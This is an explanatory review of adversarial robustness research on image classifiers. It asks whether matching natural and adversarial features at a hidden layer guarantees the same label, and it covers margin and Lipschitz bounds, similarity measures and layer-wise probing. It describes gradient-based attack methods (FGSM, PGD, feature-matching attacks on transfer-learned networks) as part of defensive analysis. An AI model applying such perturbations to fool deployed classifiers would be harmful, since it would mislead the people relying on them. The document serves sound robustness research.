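# Feature agreement between natural and adversarial inputs, and whether it secures the same classification

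## The claim and the terms it uses

An adversarial input is an ordinary input to a neural network that someone has changed slightly to make the network get it wrong. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and his colleagues shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints them.

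A classifier of this kind is a stack of layers. The first layer turns the picture's pixel values into a new list of numbers, and each later layer receives only the list produced by the layer before it. The last layer gives a score for each class. If the original and altered pictures of the panda produced almost the same numbers halfway through the network, it is hard to see how the remaining layers could classify one as a panda and the other as a gibbon. Researchers have based a training method on this intuition. They train the network to produce similar numbers for a natural (unmodified, or "clean") input and its adversarial version, expecting the same classification to follow. Whether it does depends on several things that the intuition does not separate.

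### Splitting the network in two

Here x is a natural input and x′ is its adversarial version. For a given layer, h is everything the network computes up to and including that layer, and g, the tail, is everything after it, so the network's output is g(h(x)). The numbers in h(x) are the features of x at that layer, also called its activations or representation. The feature divergence is the distance between h(x) and h(x′) under a chosen measure, and a feature penalty is a training term that grows with that distance.

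*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the usual view behind this split, in which early layers extract features and later ones learn the boundaries between classes. The notation doesn't depend on that view, and researchers cut the network in different places. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, compare features just before the final layer, so their tail is a single linear map from features to class scores. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, study transfer learning, where a developer freezes the early layers of an existing network and retrains the rest for a new task. They cut where the frozen layers end, so the tail can be several layers deep. A claim that two inputs have "similar features" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer the features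 come from and how the distance between them is measured.

The tail outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network's classification is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is where figures like 99.3% come from. Two inputs can have different logits and still get the same classification, as long as the same class has the largest logit for both. How much the logits can change without changing the classification depends on the margin, the gap between the largest logit and the second largest.

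### Attacks and the 8/255 limit

An adversarial change must be limited in size, because otherwise swapping the panda for a photograph of a gibbon would count. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. Given an input x that the network classifies correctly, a distance measure, and a limit ε, an input x′ is adversarial if it lies within ε of x, is a valid image, and receives a different top class from the network.

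For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞, and the usual limit is 8/255. Image files store the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses this limit by default. The limit is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and it varies with the data. Croce and Hein, for example, use 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

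Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can be enough to alter a classification, using a single unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The limit ε is fixed, but n grows with the size of the image. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255, the sum can therefore move by about 96 times the average size of a weight. So a tiny change to every pixel does not guarantee a tiny change to the features.

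In a deep network the attacker finds the damaging direction with gradients. Training relies on a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and on the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to bring it down. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, in order to drive the loss up. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

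x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, they set ε to 0.25. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of these altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

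Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD part of training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on natural inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each input. For inputs x with correct labels y, and a set S of allowed changes δ, the problem is

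min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack. For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the resulting images and their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of natural test images correctly, and 45.8% of images after a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on natural images with ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy on natural images, and it takes a lot of computing time, but *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a leading defence.

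The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. The figure depends on the attack as much as on the network, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to address this by combining four attacks. Two are improved forms of PGD that maximise different losses, one (FAB) looks for the smallest change that flips the class, and the last, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The mixture guards against gradient masking, where a network's gradients fail to lead the attacker to adversarial inputs that exist.

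Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences, excluding those with a random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and one classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. These corrections are relevant to any work on feature penalties from before 2020, when AutoAttack was not yet available.

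*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended networks with AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of natural images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same natural images.

### The intuition in use

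Since about 2017, researchers have inferred that inputs with similar features will be classified the same way. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, extended a form of adversarial training with a penalty on the distance between clean and adversarial features. Their stated intuition was that a small difference in the input should not drastically change the high-level features. Liu and JaJa argued that adversarial training alone only tries to put clean and adversarial images on the same side of the boundary between classes, whereas a feature penalty also puts them close together. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes a similar "feature matching" loss to make individual neurons behave more consistently.

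Chen and colleagues write that if a layer extracts similar features from two inputs, "the subsequent layers tend to classify the inputs into ...". This line of work has continued since. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) relates the alignment of hidden-layer features to accuracy, and *Ignition Phase* (2025) lists constraints on learned representations among the ways researchers try to get robust features.

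Chen and colleagues cite work on an attack as the source of their intuition. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose developers copied the early layers from a public "teacher" network. In its example, an attacker uses only the public teacher to alter a picture of a cat, within a limit, until its features at the last copied layer resemble those of a picture of a dog. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if the match is perfect, the network must classify the altered cat as a dog, whatever its later, private layers do. A defender who wants the network to classify the altered panda as a panda relies on the same reasoning.

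### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the case for a feature penalty needs four premises:

1. If two inputs have identical features at some layer, the network gives them identical outputs.
2. Features that are merely similar are close enough for the two inputs to get the same class.
3. Training can secure that similarity against attacks that did not occur in training.
4. The class that the two inputs share is the correct one.

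If all four hold, a network that has learned to keep feature divergence small will classify adversarial inputs correctly. Any one of them can fail even when the other three hold.

Premise 1 is close to a truism because the tail g is a function, so h(x) = h(x′) gives g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for any weights. It fails if the tail depends on something besides those features, such as a connection that bypasses the chosen layer or a random component that changes from run to run. Bypassing connections are common in modern image classifiers, but Wang and colleagues point out that they stay inside blocks of layers and that each block takes its input only from the block before. Comparing features at the boundary between two blocks restores the premise.

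Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker who can change the pixels only slightly can hardly ever reproduce another image's features exactly, and a defender's training does not reduce the divergence to zero either. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, which fails if the tail magnifies the remaining difference enough to overcome the margin. Chen and colleagues recognised this risk in their own method. They trained the early layers to give similar features and also constrained the Lipschitz constant of the later ones, which is the most a layer's output can change per unit of change in its input.

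Premise 3 fails if the features match only for the kind of adversarial input used in training. Adversarial training can fail in a similar way, and Teymourian and colleagues describe this failure, which is usually called catastrophic overfitting. It mostly occurs when developers save time by training against a one-step attack. Within a few passes through the training data, accuracy against that attack can rise above accuracy on natural images, while accuracy against PGD falls to nearly 0%. A feature penalty computed on the same one-step images has no obvious protection against this failure.

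Premise 4 fails if the network already misclassifies the natural input, or if training moves the features of both inputs towards those of a wrong class. Na and colleagues noted in 2017 that their distance loss encourages the two images to produce the same outputs, "not necessarily the true labels", and they kept an ordinary classification loss alongside it. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of natural images, and perfect agreement between natural and adversarial inputs would not correct those errors. A feature penalty could help with the further 18.3% of images that the network classifies correctly until AutoAttack alters them.

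## How close features must be for the classification to carry over

Premise 1 is that identical features give identical outputs. This holds only if the part of the network after the compared layer is deterministic and receives all its input through that layer, and several common designs and settings break this requirement. Premise 2 is that similar features are close enough to give the same class. A short calculation gives a distance between features below which the class cannot change.

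### When identical features give identical outputs

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) describes a network in general form as a list of steps, each of which may use the original input and the result of any earlier step. A cut through such a network has to include every result that a later step still needs.

Features compared at one point in a network can leave out information that affects the classification. In the network that Liu and JaJa trained, an attention module scores the feature vector at each position in the image against a summary of the whole image, then passes a weighted average of the position vectors to the final classifier. Two images with the same summary can have different position vectors, so matching the summaries alone would not guarantee the same classification. Liu and JaJa put their penalty on the weighted average, which is the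 classifier's only input.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) presents MOREL, a method that passes the features through an extra linear layer with fewer dimensions and compares the natural and adversarial versions there. MOREL discards this layer after training, and the classifier works from the full features. Two inputs can therefore match perfectly in the smaller space but differ in a direction that the extra layer drops and the classifier uses.

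If the tail contains a random component, identical features give the same distribution of outputs, but two single runs may give different classes. Randomised smoothing, one defence that adds noise on purpose, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, so the features of any one copy do not determine the final class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, explains that smoothing gives only probabilistic guarantees because the vote comes from a finite sample.

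Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, is easier to overlook. It shifts and rescales each feature using a mean μ and a spread σ, replacing a value v with γ(v − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are learned numbers (this omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) point out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that μ and σ are constants at test time but come from the current batch of images during training. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a value of 3 becomes 2 in a batch with mean 1 and spread 1, and 0.5 in a batch with mean 2 and spread 2. If a training program runs natural and adversarial images in separate batches, the tail in effect applies a different function to each.

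Transformers, the networks behind language models, hold a separate feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Their attention layers update each vector with a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions. A comparison of two prompts' features therefore has to cover every position that a later attention layer can use. If the features are taken below the top layer, the later layers still draw on other positions, so two prompts that agree only at the last token can lead to different predictions, even though the model predicts the next token from that position. The same condition matters when researchers copy activations from one run of a language model into another.

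A researcher who chooses the layer carefully, fixes the random draws and uses test-time statistics can make premise 1 hold exactly.

### The margin guarantee

Suppose class a has the largest logit for the natural input, and m is the margin. For any other class j, let dⱼ(u) = gₐ(u) − gⱼ(u) be the lead of class a over class j when the features are u. At the natural features, every lead is at least m. Suppose also that each lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so that moving the features by a distance r changes no lead by more than L·r. Then at the adversarial features

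dⱼ(h(x′)) ≥ m − L · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ < m / L

and in that case class a still leads every other class. Within this radius premise 2 holds for certain, whatever attack produced x′. Beyond it the label may or may not change.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved a closely related result for whole networks, with pixels in place of features. Their proof also applies to a tail because it does not depend on what the numbers in the vector represent. They use the Lipschitz constant K of the full list of logits under Euclidean (straight-line) distance to obtain a radius of m/(√2·K). The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the leading logit falls while a rival rises by the same amount. If the list of logits moves a total distance of 1, each of the two can move by 1/√2, which shrinks the gap between them by √2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*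 (2026), a review, also states the guarantee for other distance measures. If the distance is the largest change to any single number, √2 becomes 2, because both logits can move by the full amount.

The guarantee is tightest when the tail is only the final linear layer, as in Liu and JaJa's method. The lead of class a over class j is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The weights are wₐ − wⱼ, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the lead's Lipschitz constant is the length of that difference. Dividing the lead by this length gives the exact distance from the features to the boundary between the two classes.

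A large margin alone does not protect a classification from small changes to the input. Brau and colleagues found that the margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, was 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image but fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 in pixel space, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. In a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin falls much more slowly, and they can certify that the classification stays the same within a radius of about 0.24.

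A small feature distance doesn't mean much without knowing the margin m and the sensitivity L of the tail. If all the features at some layer are multiplied by 0.01 and the next layer's weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but distances between features at that layer are a hundred times smaller. L is a hundred times larger, so the protected radius m/L shrinks by the same factor.

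The guarantee also covers only agreement, so premise 4 needs separate support. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

### How sensitivity builds up across layers

For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, called the spectral norm. ReLU, the usual step between linear layers, sets negative values to zero and has a constant of 1. When one layer feeds into another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the two combined.

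Suppose the tail has three layers, each of which can at most double a distance, with distance after the last layer measured by the gaps between logits. A feature difference of size r can grow to 2r, then 4r, then 8r, so L is 8 and a margin of 4 protects a radius of only 0.5. Comparing features one layer earlier, with another layer of the same kind in the tail, would halve the radius to 0.25. This favours comparing features at a later layer, but doing so leaves more for training to secure through premise 3. If the compared "features" are the logits themselves, premise 2 is almost trivial, and nearly the whole result depends on that training.

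Tsuzuku and colleagues show that when a network adds the outputs of two branches, the sum of the branches' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the result. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, so its bound is 1 plus the constant of those layers. Ten residual blocks in a row, each with inner layers of constant 1, have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

These products are upper limits, and the true constants of real networks can be far smaller. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and leave the second alone, and the next might double the second and leave the first alone. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they double every vector, so the true constant is 2. A network's constant equals the product only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and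 Virmaux found that these directions tend not to line up in practice.

They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For small networks with two input values, they could instead search a fine grid for the steepest slope. In one such network with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the steepest slope was 17.1, so a radius based on the product would be about 1,100 times too small. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. A refined method reduced it to about 5 million, which is still far too large to certify anything useful.

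One way around this is to consider only the region where features lie. The guarantee needs L to hold only within the radius in question, so a local constant would be enough. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the true constant from above by the product of the layer constants and from below by the slopes near the data. But measured slopes don't rule out steeper places between the measured points, and an attacker searches for such places.

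### Training for a wider radius

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, in a small image classifier, most of the looseness comes from combining the layers' separate bounds. With ordinary training, the combined bound was about 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find. Replacing that global slope with a local one for each image added a further factor of only 1.13.

Their remedy, Lipschitz-margin training, penalizes a loose bound. The developer chooses a radius c. Before computing the loss, the training program adds √2·c·K to every logit except the correct one, where K is the network's current bound. The loss is then low only if the correct logit exceeds the others by enough to guarantee the radius c, so training raises the margin and lowers the bound together. In the small classifier, the factor of 39.9 fell to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than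 the median distance at which an attack succeeded against the ordinary network (0.97).

Tsuzuku and colleagues also used their method to train a 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on natural images fell from 98.31% to 96.38%, while accuracy against an attack of Euclidean size 0.5 rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. Penalising only the spectral norms of the weights gave 20.35% against the same attack, no better than ordinary training. They attribute this partly to batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of such a penalty, so any attempt to make a tail less sensitive has to take its normalisation layers into account.

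Lipschitz-margin training works on the whole network, from pixels to logits. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, applied a margin to hidden layers, which is closer to what a feature penalty needs. They estimate the distance from an input's features to the boundary between classes a and j as

(gₐ − gⱼ) / ‖∇ₕ(gₐ − gⱼ)‖

that is, the lead divided by how steeply it changes with the features. Their training loss penalises any distance shorter than a chosen minimum. The formula is exact for a linear tail. For a deeper tail it extrapolates from the slope at a single point, so it gives an estimate and no guarantee. Networks with a margin at every layer beat networks with a margin at the input only in all of their tests, and the method beat common baselines on adversarial CIFAR-10 images by up to 14%, though these results predate AutoAttack.

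A feature penalty reduces the distance on the left side of the inequality, and a hidden-layer margin increases m/L on the right. Halving the distance does not help if the tail also becomes twice as sensitive. Chen and colleagues also constrained the later layers, so they addressed both sides of the inequality.

### Certified networks and transformers

Newer certified networks are built so that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is close to the true constant of the whole network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so it doesn't matter how directions line up from layer to layer. On ImageNet, its two-billion-parameter network classifies 57.0% of natural images correctly, and for 41.2% the classification is both correct and provably stable within a Euclidean distance of 36/255. For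 a second version, trained for a radius of 1, the corresponding figures are 41.0% and 22.4%.

The guarantee is therefore usable at scale, but the radii are small. The best CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues certifies 81.7% of images at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual limit of 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, roughly twelve times the smaller radius.

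Sensitivity is harder to bound in transformers. An attention layer multiplies features by other features to decide how to mix them, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the features get larger, and no finite L covers every possible input. A finite L exists over a bounded set of features, but it can be very large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

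Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the attention layers so that a bound exists and constrained the weights throughout training. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A radius of m/10²⁶⁴ is effectively zero, but the model operated nowhere near this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline. A huge bound is therefore poor evidence that a network is fragile. It makes the guarantee too weak to show whether similar features are close enough, so that has to be tested by experiment.

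### Direction relative to the boundary

Even an exact value of L doesn't account for direction, because L is the lead's fastest rate of change in any direction. Suppose the compared layer has two features and the tail decides by the sign of the second. The natural features are (10, 0.5), so the class is "positive". With the second coordinate as the lead, the margin is 0.5, L is 1, and the protected radius is 0.5. All three candidates for the adversarial features in the table lie outside this radius.

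| Adversarial features | Euclidean distance from (10, 0.5) | Cosine similarity to (10, 0.5) | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −0.5) | 1.0 | 0.995 | No |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 9.5 | 0.74 | Yes |
| (−100, 0.5) | 110 | −0.998 | Yes |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. By either measure, the only candidate that changes the class is the one most similar to the natural features. The class changes only when the features cross the boundary, which here depends only on the second coordinate, so the first can change by any amount without effect.

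The direction of a feature change matters even more when there are many features. In a layer with 1,000 features, a random change of length 1 typically moves the features only about 0.03 towards or away from any given flat boundary, because the change is spread over all directions. An adversarial change of the same length could move them the full distance of 1 towards the boundary, so it can change the classification even when a random change of that size would not.

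The last two rows of the table also show that the converse of premise 2 is false, because inputs with the same class can have very different features. A large feature divergence therefore doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable. Penalizing the whole distance will suppress even differences that wouldn't have changed the tail's classification, which may use up capacity the network needs to tell classes apart.

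### What each similarity measure supports

Euclidean distance fits the guarantee directly. If it is below m/L for an input, that input keeps its class. An average distance over a test set doesn't allow the same conclusion, because the inputs that fail may be the few with large distances or small margins.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors. Hotegni and Peitz penalise low cosine similarity between natural and adversarial features, and argue that preserving the angle increases the change an attacker needs to cross a class boundary. In the two-feature example, the natural features lie at an angle of about 2.9 degrees to the boundary, so a cosine similarity above roughly 0.9988 guarantees the same class, but 0.995 does not. This threshold differs from input to input and depends on the boundary passing through the origin. If the tail instead classified inputs by whether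 the second coordinate exceeds 0.4, then (5, 0.25) would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to (10, 0.5) and still get the other class. Hotegni and Peitz's method, MOREL, combines the penalty with established adversarial training losses, so it doesn't rely on the angle alone.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of features instead of two vectors. Let X hold the natural features of n images, one image per row, and let Y hold the features of their adversarial versions, with each column shifted to average zero. The linear form of CKA is

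CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when images that resemble each other in X also resemble each other in Y. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling one set of features has no effect on it. That is useful for comparing two different networks, whose features have no common coordinates, but it is a serious weakness here. If an attack reversed the sign of the second coordinate for every image in the two-feature example, every class would flip and CKA would still be exactly 1.

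In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA, a similarity measure, to compare natural and adversarial features in adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, similarity stayed high through most of the network and dropped only in about the last ten of some 80 layers. Yet a network of this kind classified 87.6% of natural test images correctly and only 44.2% of adversarial ones. Features can therefore agree closely halfway through a network that loses about half of its correct answers under attack. Cianfarani and colleagues cite Ding and others, who found that CKA can fail to detect the removal of feature components that correlate strongly with accuracy, but they consider their own use of CKA unaffected and report similar findings with other measures.

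Hotegni and Peitz use class labels in an added contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. Tight, well-separated clusters secure the classification only if the tail's boundaries run between them. Suppose the tail assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre, and the natural features lie at distance r₁ from the centre of their own class and r₂ from the next nearest. Moving the features by δ increases the first distance by at most δ and reduces the second by at most δ, so the class stays the same while δ is below (r₂ − r₁)/2. For example, features 1 unit from their own centre and 5 from the next can move by anything less than 2 without changing class. A general tail need not follow the clusters, and the guarantee then again depends on its margin and Lipschitz constant. Because class-level losses use the labels,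 they also bear on premise 4, unlike a plain feature distance.

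## What happens to features layer by layer during an attack

Whether two sets of features are close enough depends on what the remaining layers do to the difference between them. Some researchers measured the distance between natural and adversarial features at each layer of real networks, and found that it grows with depth. Others trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict the class from one layer's features, and found that the probes still predict the original class until close to the output. These results are compatible, although the distances suggest that an attack disturbs the features from early on and the probes suggest that it leaves them nearly intact until the end. A distance measures how far the features have moved, while a probe tests only whether the class can still be predicted from them.

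### Small pixel changes grow with depth

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured feature divergence throughout Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Some layers produce larger numbers than others, so they divided the distance at each layer by the size of the natural features:

E = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

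Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so E = 0.1 means the features have moved by a tenth of their own size. Averaged over 30 adversarial images with a limit of 16/255, E rose as the images passed through the network, which Liao and colleagues call the error amplification effect. At the top layer, E was far lower for images with random noise in place of an attack.

To clean adversarial images before classification, Liao and colleagues trained a denoising network to bring each image as close as possible to its original, pixel by pixel. On images attacked at the 16/255 limit, the denoiser cut the average pixel distance from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error (0.0360) but raised accuracy to 36.7%. The small error left by the better denoiser grew as it passed through the classifier,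 and by the top layer the features were almost as far from the natural ones as they were without any denoising. Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to match the classifier's top-layer outputs instead of the pixels. Its images had more pixel noise than the adversarial images, but much less divergence at the top layer.

Thirty images is a small sample, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*, found the same pattern in GoogLeNet with 200 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The relative distance was small in the shallow layers and grew with depth for all three attacks they tried. So did a second measure, which compares how the total activation is spread over a layer's feature maps. (A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces across the image.)

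*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for natural images and their adversarial versions. For a photograph of a digital clock, the natural image's map is active mainly where there is something to recognise. The map for the adversarial version, which the network labels "space heater", is also active across parts of the picture with no relevant content. Xie and colleagues warn that this noise is easy to see but hard to quantify, because changing the architecture or training method tends to change the size of all the features.

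Dividing the disturbance by the size of the natural features removes part of this problem. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) used such a ratio to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The disturbance grew sharply through the layers of the ordinary network, and adversarial training limited this growth. The difference between the two networks increased fastest in the early layers.

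### Retraining early and late layers

If a network's vulnerability comes from its early layers, retraining them should make it robust, and retraining only the late layers should not. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel tested this by dividing several trained image classifiers into six blocks, resetting some of the blocks, and retraining only those. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network became robust when they retrained its early blocks adversarially, but not when they retrained only its late blocks that way. Retraining the first two blocks of a robust network on natural images removed its robustness, with little effect on natural accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle blocks also strongly affected robustness.

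Bakiskan and colleagues ran similar experiments and published the accuracy for every possible cut. Their ResNet has an initial convolution followed by four stages. Against a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, it classified 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after full adversarial training and none after ordinary training. The table gives the robust accuracy of networks that combine the two kinds of training.

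| Early layers | Late layers | Part retrained second | Cut after stage 2 | Cut after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Adversarial | Late | 17.5% | Failed to learn |
| Natural | Adversarial | Early | 0.0% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | Natural | Late | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| Adversarial | Natural | Early | 29.8% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Late | 47.3% | 45.1% |

Robustness depends heavily on the early layers. Retraining only the first convolution on natural images reduced robust accuracy from 48.4% to 13.4%, and retraining the first two reduced it to about 2%. When naturally trained layers were frozen through stage 3, adversarial training of the rest failed and left the network at chance accuracy. Bakiskan and colleagues think the disturbance has grown too large by that point for the later layers to learn from their input.

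Siddiqui and Breuel go further, concluding that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. The table does not fully support "sufficient". When the layers up to the end of stage 2 are adversarially trained, robust accuracy is 47.3% if the tail then learns from adversarial images, but 12.5% if it learns from natural images. The early layers have the same weights in both cases (only the running statistics of their normalisation layers can differ), so an attacker can produce much the same feature changes in both. Most of the difference in robustness must come from the tail. The margin guarantee would lead us to expect this, since the protected radius m/L depends entirely on the tail.

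The order of training also matters. With a cut after stage 3, adversarial early layers and a natural tail reach 45.8% if the tail was trained first, but only 29.3% if it was trained afterwards. A likely explanation is that early layers trained against attacks on the whole network can learn to suppress the particular differences that the existing tail magnifies, whereas a tail trained afterwards, on natural images alone, can rely on features that an attacker can still change. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but these gaps are large.

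Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the overall distributions of natural and adversarial feature vectors. They sampled 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images after each of four blocks of a ResNet-50 and projected them onto a plane. In an ordinary network, the natural and adversarial vectors formed different clouds after the first block, and the clouds hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the clouds matched closely, yet attacks still often succeeded. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that these attacks probably turn one natural-looking set of features into another. For example, an altered image of a cat may have features that are normal for a dog. Matching distributions are therefore a much weaker condition than a match between each image's features and those of its own adversarial version, which premise 2 requires.

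### The original class stays readable

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, asked whether the intermediate-layer features of an image that the network misclassifies also resemble those of the wrong class. They fine-tuned a ResNet152 image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. They then froze it and trained a linear probe on the features of each layer, numbered 0 to 53.

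The first test used 128 adversarial images at 8/255, each intended to make the full network output a chosen wrong class. Probe accuracy on these images was only slightly lower than on natural images at every layer except the last few. The probability that the probes assigned to the attacker's chosen class rose only in those last layers. For example, when the network classified an altered image of a dog as a car, probes at most layers still classified it as a dog.

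They then attacked the probes themselves, using 512 attacks, and reported results for layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. The attacked probe's accuracy dropped to zero and nearby probes also lost accuracy, but distant ones mostly kept theirs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split into early, middle and late layers, in which an attack on one group does not generally carry over to the others.

Based on similar experiments, the 2024 workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* proposes that deep networks' internal representations are more robust by default than researchers had thought.

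Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues report a similar but much more tentative result for a transformer in *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*. They trained probes for simple concepts such as colour and shape on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. As they altered a photograph of a lemon until the classifier labelled it a tomato, the concept "ovaloid" faded and "sphere" appeared at layer 11, but the "sphere" probe did not respond at layers 0 and 6. When they altered a lemon photograph until it was classified as a banana, the "yellow" probe stayed the same at all three layers, as it should, since both fruits are yellow. They call these results preliminary and are not fully confident that their probes measure the concepts they are named after.

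### Why agreement between probes is not enough

The attack must have changed the features in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment, even at layers where the probe gave the same answer for both images. By premise 1, a deterministic tail can give two different outputs only if it receives different features. The probe's answers do not show how large the difference was.

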